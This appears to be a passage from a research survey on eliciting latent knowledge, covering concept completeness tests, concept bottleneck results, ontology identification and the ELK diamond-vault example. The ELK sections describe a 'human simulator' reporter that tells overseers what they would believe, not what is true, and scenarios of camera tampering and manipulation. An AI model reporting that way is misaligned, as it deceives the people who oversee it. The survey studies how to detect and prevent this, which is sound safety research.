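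In the invented drug case, c is the unnamed distinction between kinds of tissue and Y is whether the patient responds. Users could ask any number of textbook questions about the tissue and still not know whether the patient will respond, but one question about the response would settle it. People can lack a concept and still be able to name its consequences. Premise 3 should therefore be judged against everything people can ask about, including outcomes, which makes it harder to satisfy than a comparison of two technical vocabularies would suggest.

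To elicit Y, somebody has to think of asking about it, and the answers about a and b contain no hint that anything is missing. The model also has to represent Y in a form that the method can find. Users learn that this patient will respond but not why, which is a loss if they hope to design a better drug or check the model's reasoning. The further claim that questions in familiar concepts are enough for safety comes up in work on ontology identification.

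### A concept a million bits long

For the cost limit, suppose people have all the relevant distinctions, say 20 yes-or-no properties of a tissue sample. These divide the possible samples into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and a concept built from them includes or excludes each cell. Specifying an arbitrary concept therefore takes about a million bits. Shorthand does not help in general, because fewer than one concept in a thousand can have a description 11 or more bits shorter. At eight bits per character, the full description would take about 131,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words. Ordinary English carries far less than eight bits per character, so a description in English would be much longer.

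This is a worst case. A concept that depends on only three of the 20 properties takes about 18 bits, 10 to say which three and 8 to say which of their combinations count. Other concepts depend on every property and are still easy to state, such as "an odd number of the 20 properties are present", which picks out 524,288 cells. So the calculation shows how long a description can get, but not how long it is for the concepts that models use. A model that generalises well presumably relies on distinctions that are simple in its own terms, but these may still be complex in human terms.

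The length of a concept's description also matters only to people who want to ask about the concept itself. The users in the drug case can ask about the patient's response in one sentence, however many bits it would take to define the tissue group. A new word of the kind Hewitt and colleagues propose would let people refer to the concept briefly, though somebody would still have to learn what the word means.

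Models can also fail to state a concept accurately even when words for it exist. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), language models saw a set of examples and then predicted the answers for new cases, with accuracies between 0.67 and 0.83. The same models also stated the concept behind the examples, but predictions based on these statements reached only 0.50 to 0.63. The models tended to over-specify the concept. Words for these concepts must have existed, because the researchers knew the target concepts and could compare them with the stated ones part by part.

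### Models that must predict through human concepts

Researchers can delete a concept from a concept bottleneck model to see what happens, which they can't do with human language. In this type of classifier, one part of the network estimates which human concepts from a list, such as stripes or a long bill, are present in an image. Another part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) points out that the listed concepts limit the model's accuracy, because all the information used for the prediction passes through them.

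Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, shortened the list of concepts and measured the loss in accuracy. One task was to recognise 200 species of birds, with either 112 concepts or 22. The other was to recognise 50 kinds of animals, with either 85 concepts or nine: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. They also tested models with a side channel of 20 additional variables that had no assigned meaning. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

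| | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concepts and side channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Simple classifier given the true concept values | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

(The ordinary network differs between the long and short lists because Marcou and colleagues matched its size to the number of concepts.)

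With a complete list, working through human concepts reduced performance by almost nothing. Shortening the list lowered it by 22 points on the birds and 24 on the animals. The side channel recovered most of the loss on the birds and nearly all of it on the animals.

The animal result better illustrates a coverage limit. A simple classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2% accuracy, whereas the model with the side channel reached 91.8%, so that model must have used information that the classifier could not get from the nine concepts. On the birds, the true values of the 22 concepts would have allowed 84.9%, but the bottleneck model reached only 47.9%, so much of its error came from predicting those concepts wrongly. With 112 concepts, many of them overlapping, a few wrong predictions probably matter less.

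A drawback of the side channel is that nobody knows what its variables mean. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged it to 500 variables and trained the model without special precautions, correcting the human concepts by hand left the accuracy almost unchanged. The concepts could still be inspected, but they hardly influenced the answer. Adding a training objective that penalised wrong answers after the concepts had been corrected restored their influence.

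### Testing a set of questions for gaps

If a list of concepts can be incomplete, it would help to have a measure of how incomplete it is. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a score for this:

η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

Here A_concepts is the best accuracy any predictor can reach from the concept values, A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means the concepts capture everything the model uses for the task, and 0 means they are useless for it. As a rough illustration, if the ordinary network is the model and chance is 2% for the 50 animals, the score falls from about 0.99 with 85 concepts to about 0.73 with nine.

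This score requires correct answers, which nobody has for a task beyond human ability. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as how well the concepts recover the model's own prediction, and treats comparison with true labels as an alternative. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define the label-free version exactly in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. Their model completeness error is the smallest average error (in the root-mean-square sense) with which any function of the concept values can reproduce the model's outputs. They also prove an upper bound on it. For example, if the model's internal activations can be rebuilt from the concept values with an average error of 0.05, and the output never changes more than twice as fast as the activations, then the completeness error is at most 0.1.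 A large error in rebuilding the activations does not imply a large completeness error, because the activations that are hard to rebuild may be irrelevant to the output.

Kůr and colleagues treat a concept as anything that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. The answers to a yes-or-no question do this, so a set of questions can be tested in the same way. In the drug case, one would use a label-free method to answer every textbook question about each of several thousand patients, and separately have the model predict who will respond to the drug. Then one would train a second predictor to reproduce the model's prediction from the textbook answers alone, and check it on other patients. The test doesn't require knowing which patients really respond. If even a flexible predictor with plenty of data falls well short, the model's prediction probably depends on something that the questions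 leave out.

In the eight-state example, the best predictor of Y from the answers about a and b would match the model half the time and score 0. The test would show people who had never thought of c that it exists, but not what it is. The cases where the predictor fails would be a good place to start looking. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) describes a hypothetical system that detects gaps in its human vocabulary and highlights the relevant parts of an input so that people can suggest the missing concept.

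A shortfall can have other causes. The bird classifier did badly partly because it misidentified some concepts, and a label-free method also gives some wrong answers. If the method has found the wrong concept for some questions, rewording those questions might remove the shortfall without any new concept.

### Contradictions between familiar concepts

In March 2026, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues proposed in *Concept frustration* to look for contradictions among the concepts people already have. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to grow as the other shrinks, but on a round Earth, diving into the ocean brings both poles closer. The traveller lacks the concept of depth, and the sign of this gap is that two familiar concepts stop relating to each other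 as expected.

Their test compares the directions for known concepts in a model's activations with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into recurring features without using labels. Two known concepts and one such feature are "frustrated" if the signs of their similarities are inconsistent. For example, the two polar distances have negative similarity, but depth opposes both, which would suggest that the distances go together. Parisini and colleagues measure similarity by giving weight only to differences that affect the model's prediction. Ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably reveal the contradictions.

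In 50 simulations of each world, the average frustration score was 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one. The difference is statistically significant, but the flat Earth should have had no frustration of this kind, so a score of 0.13 on a new problem would be hard to interpret without a comparison case.

A more serious problem for a test of questions is that a missing concept need not contradict anything. Parisini and colleagues also generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how the missing concepts related to the known ones. When the missing and known concepts were unrelated, an ordinary network reached 93.5% accuracy and a bottleneck model 78.3%, so the missing concepts clearly mattered, yet the frustration score was at its lowest. The bit c in the eight-state example is this kind of missing concept because it is independent of both a and b. The completeness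 test would detect it, but the search for contradictions would probably miss it.

The results on real data are modest. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from their positive and negative sentiment, with the intensity of the sentiment as the missing concept. The other was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. Restoring the missing concept lowered the frustration score in both tasks, each time with a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.5% in the first task and from 63.9% to 75.5% in the second, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the missing concepts in advance because they produced a contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that the score can fall when people restore a concept they deliberately left out, which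 is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

### Where the analogy fails

These experiments removed only named human concepts. They measure what happens when a list omits something people could have included, and the results might be different for a machine concept.

A bottleneck model also has to make its prediction from the listed concepts, whereas a language model can use all the information it has. The 24 points lost on the animals correspond to what people would lose if they worked out the outcome themselves from the model's answers. They could avoid the loss by asking the model about the outcome directly. People also don't have to stick to a fixed list of questions. Once a test reveals a gap, a new combination of familiar words may be enough to fill it.

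A set of questions could also look better than it is because the probabilities from a label-free method might carry information beyond the answers themselves. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) trained a bottleneck model on a task with three concepts but named only two of them. When the training put little weight on matching the named concepts, the model seemed to pass additional information through the bottleneck. For example, a probability of 0.73 for "inflamed" could partly reflect a distinction unrelated to inflammation, and a second predictor could use it. Rounding the answers to yes or no before running the completeness test would remove most of this leakage.

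The test also needs people to name an outcome to predict. A shortfall can reveal a distinction that affects the patient's response, but one that affects only outcomes nobody has thought to ask about will stay hidden, because the textbook questions will still pass the test.

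## Ontology identification and the translation of a model's knowledge into human terms

A completeness test can show that a set of questions leaves something out, but it relies on each answer being about the concept the questioner had in mind. This requires matching human concepts to parts of the model's representation, a problem called ontology identification. Researchers first encountered it when trying to give artificial agents goals, about ten years before they applied the idea to questions.

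### Goals that lose their meaning

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its picture of the world. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

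Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal through sensor readings, whose meaning does not depend on the agent's model of physics. But people care about the temperature, not the reading, and an agent built to produce a certain reading may tamper with the thermometer. De Blanc wanted instead to translate the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. Let U be the function that gives each state of the old model a value, and let φ map states of the new model to states of the old one. A new state s then has the value U(φ(s)). If no single old state fits, φ gives each old state a probability.

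To find φ, de Blanc also looked for a map in the other direction, and required that each model could be used in place of the other. To test this, one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A computer search adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

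The test case was an agent in a corridor. It had modelled the corridor as four cells, then discovered that there were five. It could step left or right, and it could see only whether it was at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. The best map from ten runs of the search was as follows.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
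| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, and this transfers perfectly. Other concepts, such as "the left half of the corridor", transfer less well. In the old model, that phrase means cells 1 and 2. Under the map, new cells 1 and 2 are in the left half, cells 4 and 5 are not, and the middle cell is in it with a probability of about 0.5. The probability is 0.5 because the old concept doesn't determine whether the middle cell is in the left half, not because the agent's location is uncertain. The middle cell is therefore a very small example of the fit limit.

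A goal may also have no counterpart in the model an agent has learned. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a goal consists of specifications that the agent matches against its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example is a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple, to separate the difficulty of translating it from the vagueness of human values. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons and counts the carbon atoms that bond with exactly four others.

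The article *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical program built to maximise diamond by programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. The program can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, a person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. The program cannot represent that conclusion, so its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation.

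Even a program that could make the switch would have to decide new cases, such as whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's definition answers this by allowing any number of neutrons, but only somebody who knew about neutrons could have written it. The article also points out that a program would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, so a model's ontology can diverge from ours without such a discovery.

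### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) moved the problem from an agent's goals to a trained model's answers. Its title, shortened to ELK, now names the problem of making a model report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond on a pedestal in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video also looks good if somebody steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. People would like to ask it, "Is the diamond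 still on the pedestal?"

Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions, and people train it on cases where they are confident of the answer.

To work out what such a reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. Once some variables have been observed, the net gives probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

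A direct translator finds the point the diamond occupies in the predictor's net and looks up which human value covers it. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video from that net, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
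| A robber tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No | No |
| A robber tampers with the camera flawlessly | No | No | Yes |

People can label the first three situations correctly, and the two reporters agree on them. Both therefore achieve the same training loss, so the data favour neither. If somebody labels the flawless robbery by mistake, the label will be "Yes", and training will favour the human simulator.

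De Blanc's method has the same weakness. According to Christiano and colleagues, a vault with a perfectly deceived camera behaves, as far as a person can see, like a vault where the diamond is safe. The map that best preserves the human model's predictions will therefore translate the first situation into the second.

A label-free method removes the pressure to copy mistaken labels, but a human simulator can still satisfy its consistency rules. A person who concludes that the diamond is in the room also denies that it is gone, so a probe that tracked this person's beliefs would do well on the CCS loss. Christiano and colleagues consider much stricter checks that compare a reporter's answers across many situations. They suspect that a reporter can always cheat consistently, since otherwise the checks would determine the truth on their own, but they say this argument is far from watertight.

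### Why a larger predictor makes translation harder

Training that favours the simpler reporter might select a direct translator over a human simulator, but this may stop working as the predictor grows. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, whereas the dictionary may get longer. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters and the dictionary needs one for every thousand variables in the predictor. The dictionary then needs only 1 million parameters for a predictor with a billion variables, but 100 million for one with 100 billion, which makes the simulator the simpler reporter.

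Penalising computation time runs into a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach, because the predictor has already done most of the reasoning that a direct translator needs, while a human simulator may have to do its own reasoning.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last. The predictor should represent the theft of a diamond before it represents the video, so an honest answer would be available earlier than one based on what people would believe from the video. In the counterexample, a robber sabotages the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it may still be undecided. A reporter that answers "Yes" whenever the diamond will be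 safe or people will believe it is safe can then answer sooner than an honest one.

None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in every case they could imagine, so they rejected any proposal for which they found a single plausible counterexample. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

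### Narrow elicitation

For a counterexample to count, the reporter has to give a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues require that

- the model understands the question, for which it is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms;
- the answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete and the case is not borderline;
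- the model knows that the answer is wrong, most clearly when it correctly predicts the effects of an event while reporting that the event did not happen.

They reserve the term "ontology identification" for the part of ELK where the model reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They admit that they cannot specify exactly what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's reasoning contains nothing people would recognise as a concept. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

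The three conditions exclude fit problems almost by definition, because a question without a definite answer cannot have an unambiguously wrong one. They also exclude coverage problems. Christiano and colleagues aim for what they call "narrow" elicitation, which seeks answers only to questions that already mean something to people, and they accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

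They nevertheless think that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. A model might predict that a plan will lead to a future in which everybody looks safe and happy. The ordinary explanation is that people went on living normally and the cameras recorded it. But the cameras might be showing a film, the people might be actors, or tiny machines might be controlling their neurons. In these cases, things look normal only because somebody deliberately made them look that way. People need to know whether the ordinary explanation is true, which they can ask in familiar terms. If it is false, they can reject the plan without understanding what happened instead, so even an answer such as "something beyond your understanding" would be enough.

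The same approach handles some differences in ontology. A model might represent a chair as a constantly changing pattern in physical fields, with no object that persists. If somebody asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the model should say yes, because the chair looks the same for the usual reasons. If somebody has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, the model should not say that nothing happened to the chair.

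The argument also holds that people can leave hard questions about what is good to their future selves, who will have better concepts, as long as they stay safe and keep learning. At each stage, they only need to judge the near future, such as whether a person will be fed, free and unharmed tomorrow. Borderline cases should rarely arise, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The argument assumes that an AI system can keep people safe without falling behind less careful competitors.

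### When the thing that matters has no name

Suppose a robotic surgeon proposes an operation that would turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The owner doesn't know that biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. After the operation every organ would work, so in the owner's terms the dog would arguably be healthy, but it could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. The owner has no concept for what would go wrong but can still ask, "Will the dog be alive in two months?" As with the drug, asking about an outcome makes up for the missing concept.

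Narrow elicitation works less well when the harm never appears in a familiar outcome. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, this person sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They have been well fed and healthy throughout, and in hindsight they cannot find a moment when anything went wrong. They do not know how to ask a question that would distinguish the manipulation from an ordinary change of mind.

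Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation would not detect this. They propose comparing many possible futures that look equally good from the present. If 999 out of 1,000 possible advertisements leave the person thinking paperclips are a poor use of a life, the one exception should carry little weight, even if nobody knows how that advertisement works.

They also describe a case where the comparison gives the wrong result. Suppose 99 out of 100 possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms. The opinions of the mad would then prevail in most possible futures. Correcting this would require adding a preference for the conditions to which people are adapted. The method also requires a model to report what would have happened if another agent had acted differently, which Christiano and colleagues think may remain an open problem even after somebody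 solves narrow ELK.

Questions about familiar outcomes may therefore be enough for safety, but only with another defence against harms that those outcomes don't reveal. That defence is still a rough proposal. Even if it worked, it would keep people safe without revealing the model's knowledge to them.

### What a perfect translation would leave out

In the online discussion of ELK, someone asked what it would require of a Go program whose user knows almost nothing about Go. Another participant replied that the program may have no hidden knowledge that is meaningful to this user, in which case ELK requires nothing of it. The program only has to report facts about the board in concepts the user already has, not teach the game or explain why it chose a move. The same participant recommended experiments with amateurs, who have many Go concepts but play far worse than the program.

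Even a complete beginner has some relevant concepts, since anyone who knows that games have winners can ask who is winning. But according to the reply, a missing concept does not count as a failure of ELK.

If researchers found the exact correspondence between every human concept and the model's representation, the fit limit would matter much less. The method would use a concept's counterpart where one exists. If the counterpart is incomplete, as in the middle cell of the corridor, the method could indicate that the question has no definite answer.

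Part of the selection limit would also disappear, because the reporter could no longer report what a person would believe instead of what is true. Unclear instructions would remain a problem. Wen and colleagues asked for the better poem but wanted the one about the sun, and even a perfect translation of "better" would not have conveyed that intention.

The effort of translation would be less of a limit for questions in familiar concepts, because the translation could have millions of parameters without anyone having to read it. Putting a machine concept into words would take as much effort as before.

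A perfect translator would not change the coverage limit. In the world with eight states, people would still miss the third bit unless they thought to ask about Y. Something similar could have happened with jade. In 1763, nobody knew that the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a lump of jadeite in a vault had somehow turned into nephrite, the correct answer to "Is the jade still there?" would have been yes, even with a perfect translation.

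One proposal would have the reporter add a warning in such cases. The reporter would answer the question under various ways people might later refine their concepts. For example, the answer would be no if "jade" came to mean jadeite and yes if it came to mean nephrite. Because the answers differ, the reporter would say "yes" but add that this leaves out something people don't yet understand. Like the completeness test, this would reveal a gap without filling it. With a model far ahead of human science, nearly every answer might need the warning.

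### Too many translations

The discussion so far has assumed that a correct translation exists, even if it is hard to find. The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned this assumption for human languages. In 1960 he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist cannot settle which is right by pointing and asking, because each translation can be made to fit the answers by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that different translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them right.

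This kind of indeterminacy is often harmless for elicitation. If two translations give the same answer to every question in every situation, it doesn't matter in practice which one a reporter uses. The danger comes from translations that agree in the cases people can check but disagree in others.

Many different translations can fit the answers people have checked. Suppose a predictor distinguishes eight states and people have checked the answer to a yes-or-no question in five of them. The other three can take any combination of answers, so 2³ = 8 translations fit, and only one is intended. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 states, and if people have checked 1,000, the number of translations that fit is 2 to the power of 1,047,576. A label-free method starts with no checked answers, so it recovers the intended translation only if that is also the one the method ranks as simplest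 or most salient.

A critic of ELK has stated this worry in terms of logic. Training a reporter resembles searching for an interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes the trainers' sentences true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. An interpretation might take "the diamond" to refer to an egg and "the vault" to refer to the kitchen. "The diamond is in the vault" is then true while both objects stay where they are, and it stays true if somebody steals the diamond but leaves the egg. A reporter using this interpretation would translate faithfully by its own definitions, so a guarantee of honest translation would not exclude it.

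But people can know more about a model than Quine's linguist knows about the speakers, because they can inspect its internals. The critic suggests training the reporter on the judgements of specialists who study how networks compute, and tracing each representation from when it first appears in training. "Neptune" refers to a certain planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846, and a representation's history might determine its meaning in a similar way.

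Christiano and colleagues tried to use the predictor's internals automatically. A direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor. For example, it might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce nonsense in any other network. A human simulator works with every predictor that represents the video in the same way, so training could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by including a few spot checks and outputting nonsense whenever the predictor is not the expected one. If the predictor is simple to describe, these checks add almost nothing to the reporter.

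Christiano and colleagues warn that researchers who inspect a predictor may read into it the structure they are looking for if their translation is more complex than the predictor itself.

### An attempt to prove that automatic translation is impossible

Another line of criticism assumes that automatic ontology identification works and tries to derive an absurd result. People supply correct answers for a set of easy cases, and the procedure returns a reporter with two guarantees. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. That case can then be added to the easy set and the procedure run again. If the guarantees hold every time and the collection of cases is finite, the reporter will eventually have answered every case correctly. A few simple answers about diamonds would then be enough to get correct answers even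 to questions that depend on human values. This seems incredible, but the people who proposed the argument say they found no formal contradiction.

One reply is that no real procedure is perfectly safe. If each round is 99% reliable, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without a mistake is about 50%. Accepting only answers that several reporters agree on would help if their mistakes were independent, but reporters trained on the same cases will probably share many of them.

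Repetition also adds no information. If the easy answers are compatible with two possible worlds in which a hard case has different answers, further rounds cannot reveal which world is real. A reporter that must never give a false "yes" would have to answer "no" to the hard case. When there are infinitely many cases, progress in every round does not guarantee that the procedure reaches them all. Suppose a program can judge the topic of any essay below a certain length. Each round, it learns to handle essays one character over its current limit by deleting a space at the end. It can improve this way forever and still never judge a long essay that ends in a letter.

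In the reply that matters most for narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues limit the collection to cases where the truth is unambiguous. A flawless robbery qualifies because the diamond is clearly gone, even though nobody can see that it is, but a mirror-image dog arguably doesn't. A reporter could extend its answers from visible robberies to invisible ones and no further, and a planner could choose only plans for which the answer is clearly yes.

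The reporter would still have to recognise where the clear cases end. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original for its owner's likely purposes, but a mirror-image dog would starve on ordinary food. The geometric change is the same in both cases, so whether it matters depends on what people want from diamonds and dogs. The reporter could not learn this from easy questions about whether a diamond is in a room, although a language model would have learned a good deal about it from training on human text.

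## Whether a stronger model represents answers to human questions

Every label-free method works only if the model computes whether the sentence it is given is true and represents the result in a form the method can read. A model can have all the information needed to answer a question without meeting this condition.

### Facts without an answer

Suppose the model in the world with eight states stores the bits a and c along separate directions in its activations, but has never had to compute the outcome Y, which is 1 when a and c differ. A linear probe, like the one in CCS, takes a weighted sum of the two bits and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. To recover Y, it would have to separate the combinations (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1) with a straight line, which is impossible. The best linear probe gets three of the four combinations right, or 75%. If the model does compute Y and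 stores it along a third direction, a linear probe can recover it perfectly.

A more flexible probe could calculate Y from a and c, and would learn to do so if trained on the correct answers. Without those answers, nothing in particular favors Y over a or c, because each of the three divides the states into equal halves and gives consistent answers to a yes-or-no question. ICM has a small advantage because it uses the model's output, so the model itself can calculate Y, but only if the question prompts it to.

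### Knowledge with no connection to language

Soon after the CCS results came out, one of the method's developers raised the serious worry that a model might have superhuman beliefs about the world without checking the sentences it reads against them. The developer compared such a model to MuZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself and has superhuman concepts with no connection to language.

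Keeping track of what is true, or at least of what people would consider true, helps a language model predict ordinary text. It helps less when nobody can evaluate the claim, such as a claim about which patients will respond to an untested drug, because hardly any pretraining text depends on whether that claim is true.

The developer nevertheless expected a superhuman language model to represent the truth of such sentences, either by default or after a modest change to its prompt or training. The argument starts with a hypothetical prompt that lists questions too hard for any person, along with their correct answers. If the model has the information to answer another question of the same kind, it should give the correct answer, because a good predictor continues the pattern. To do this, it must represent whether the writer of the text is telling the truth, and therefore whether each answer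 is true.

How quickly the model would infer that a writer is always right depends on its starting probability. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the writer is always right and a 99% probability that the writer is guessing. A writer who is always right is twice as likely as a guesser to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, so each correct answer doubles the odds that the writer is always right. The probability rises to 24% after five correct answers and 91% after ten. If the model starts at one in a million, it needs about 20 correct answers to reach 50%. The model can only update if it compares the answers with what it has learned.

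In practice, nobody has the correct answers to put in the prompt, and a single unanswered question gives the model no sign that a superhuman writer is involved. The developer suggested a prompt that makes such a writer seem reasonably likely. On this view, it should also be much easier to get a model to consider whether a sentence is true than to get it to say whether it is, and a method that reads activations only needs the model to consider it.

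The type of training probably matters too. The developer imagined a model that learns to predict news articles from their dates of publication and becomes good at predicting future ones. This model would learn about the future only because doing so helps it predict sentences. The model in the invented drug case learned from tissue measurements as well as medical text. If its training never required it to link the two, it could represent the unnamed distinction without connecting it to medical vocabulary. Reports of drug trials might provide a link, since they describe patients' responses in words.

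### How simply the truth is encoded

In the discussion that followed, another researcher agreed with most of this, accepting that the model would continue a list of correct answers and would in some sense represent their truth. But the researcher asked how simply one can decode that representation, compared with a reporter that uses the model's knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the training loss.

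If truth lies along a single direction, answering honestly is simple. With 10,000 numbers in each activation, a linear probe needs 10,001 parameters, while a human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. Ordinary training on human labels would then tend to find the honest answer too, provided it favours simple solutions. So the respondent thought that how the model encodes truth mattered more than whether training uses labels. The respondent also had no clear picture of why a model that understands things people don't would encode the truth of human sentences simply.

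The developer expected truth in future models to resemble sentiment in current ones, which simple probes can read, and asked what the relevant difference was. Both gave rough odds:

- The developer put the probability that the hypothesis is true "in the relevant sense" at about 75–80%. Most of this came from the qualification that a modest change to the prompt or training would be enough.
- The respondent thought that simple decoding was more likely than not, at least for some time past human level. For every approach to fail, the respondent felt, something rather strange would have to happen.

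These two judgements concern somewhat different claims, and neither rests on results from superhuman questions. The developer said that the CCS experiments did not address whether models would represent answers unknown to people.

They also interpreted the experiments differently. The developer was surprised that unlabelled activations could match zero-shot answers. The respondent expected a model's activations to clearly represent whatever it was about to output, so for this purpose only the improvement over zero-shot counted. The respondent estimated that CCS had closed about half the gap between zero-shot answers and a probe trained on correct labels. The averages reported earlier give a smaller share, 24% (4.0 of 16.5 points) when measured from the adjusted zero-shot baseline and 40% from the unadjusted one.

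The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because a probe trained on labels may learn what the task is as well as where the model encodes the answer. Both probes were linear, so the comparison provides little evidence about answers encoded nonlinearly. In preliminary tests, the developer found that a small neural network probe did about as well as a linear one but less reliably.

The respondent was mainly concerned about models that have no human text to tie their beliefs to sentences, and the proposed test was to try label-free methods on programs such as Go players. This is hard to do because a Go program takes in board positions, so nobody can give it a question that ends in "Yes" or "No". For some questions, one could build contrast pairs from the boards themselves. If one swaps the colours of all the stones, the player to move and the points that compensate White for moving second, a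 position that Black is winning becomes one that White is winning. But the swap also reverses which player has more stones on the board, so a method would have to distinguish winning from having more stones. For a question about one corner of the board, it isn't obvious what the opposite position would be.

### A question that people answer badly

Language models have at least passed an easier test, on a question that people answer little better than chance. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts from a research collection and asked models which post in each pair was more likely to be the one written by a man. The only consistency rule was that A could not be more likely than B while B was also more likely than A.

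Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators through a freelancing website. All were native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. They labelled 48 training examples for use in prompts and 100 test examples for estimating human accuracy.

| Answers from | Accuracy on the test set (%) |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 60 |
| Llama fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model | 77.0 |
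| Llama with ICM | 79.7 |
| Llama with gold labels | 80.5 |

On the training examples the annotators scored only 53.8%, so as examples for a prompt their labels were almost worthless.

The human figure is fairly rough, since with 100 test examples an observed accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 50% to 70%. It also seems to be an average over individual annotators, because no whole number of correct answers out of 48 gives 53.8%, but 129 correct labels out of 240 (five for each example) does. If five people were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 68% of the time. Their mistakes were probably not independent, so voting would help less. Either way, the majority vote would still have been less accurate than ICM.

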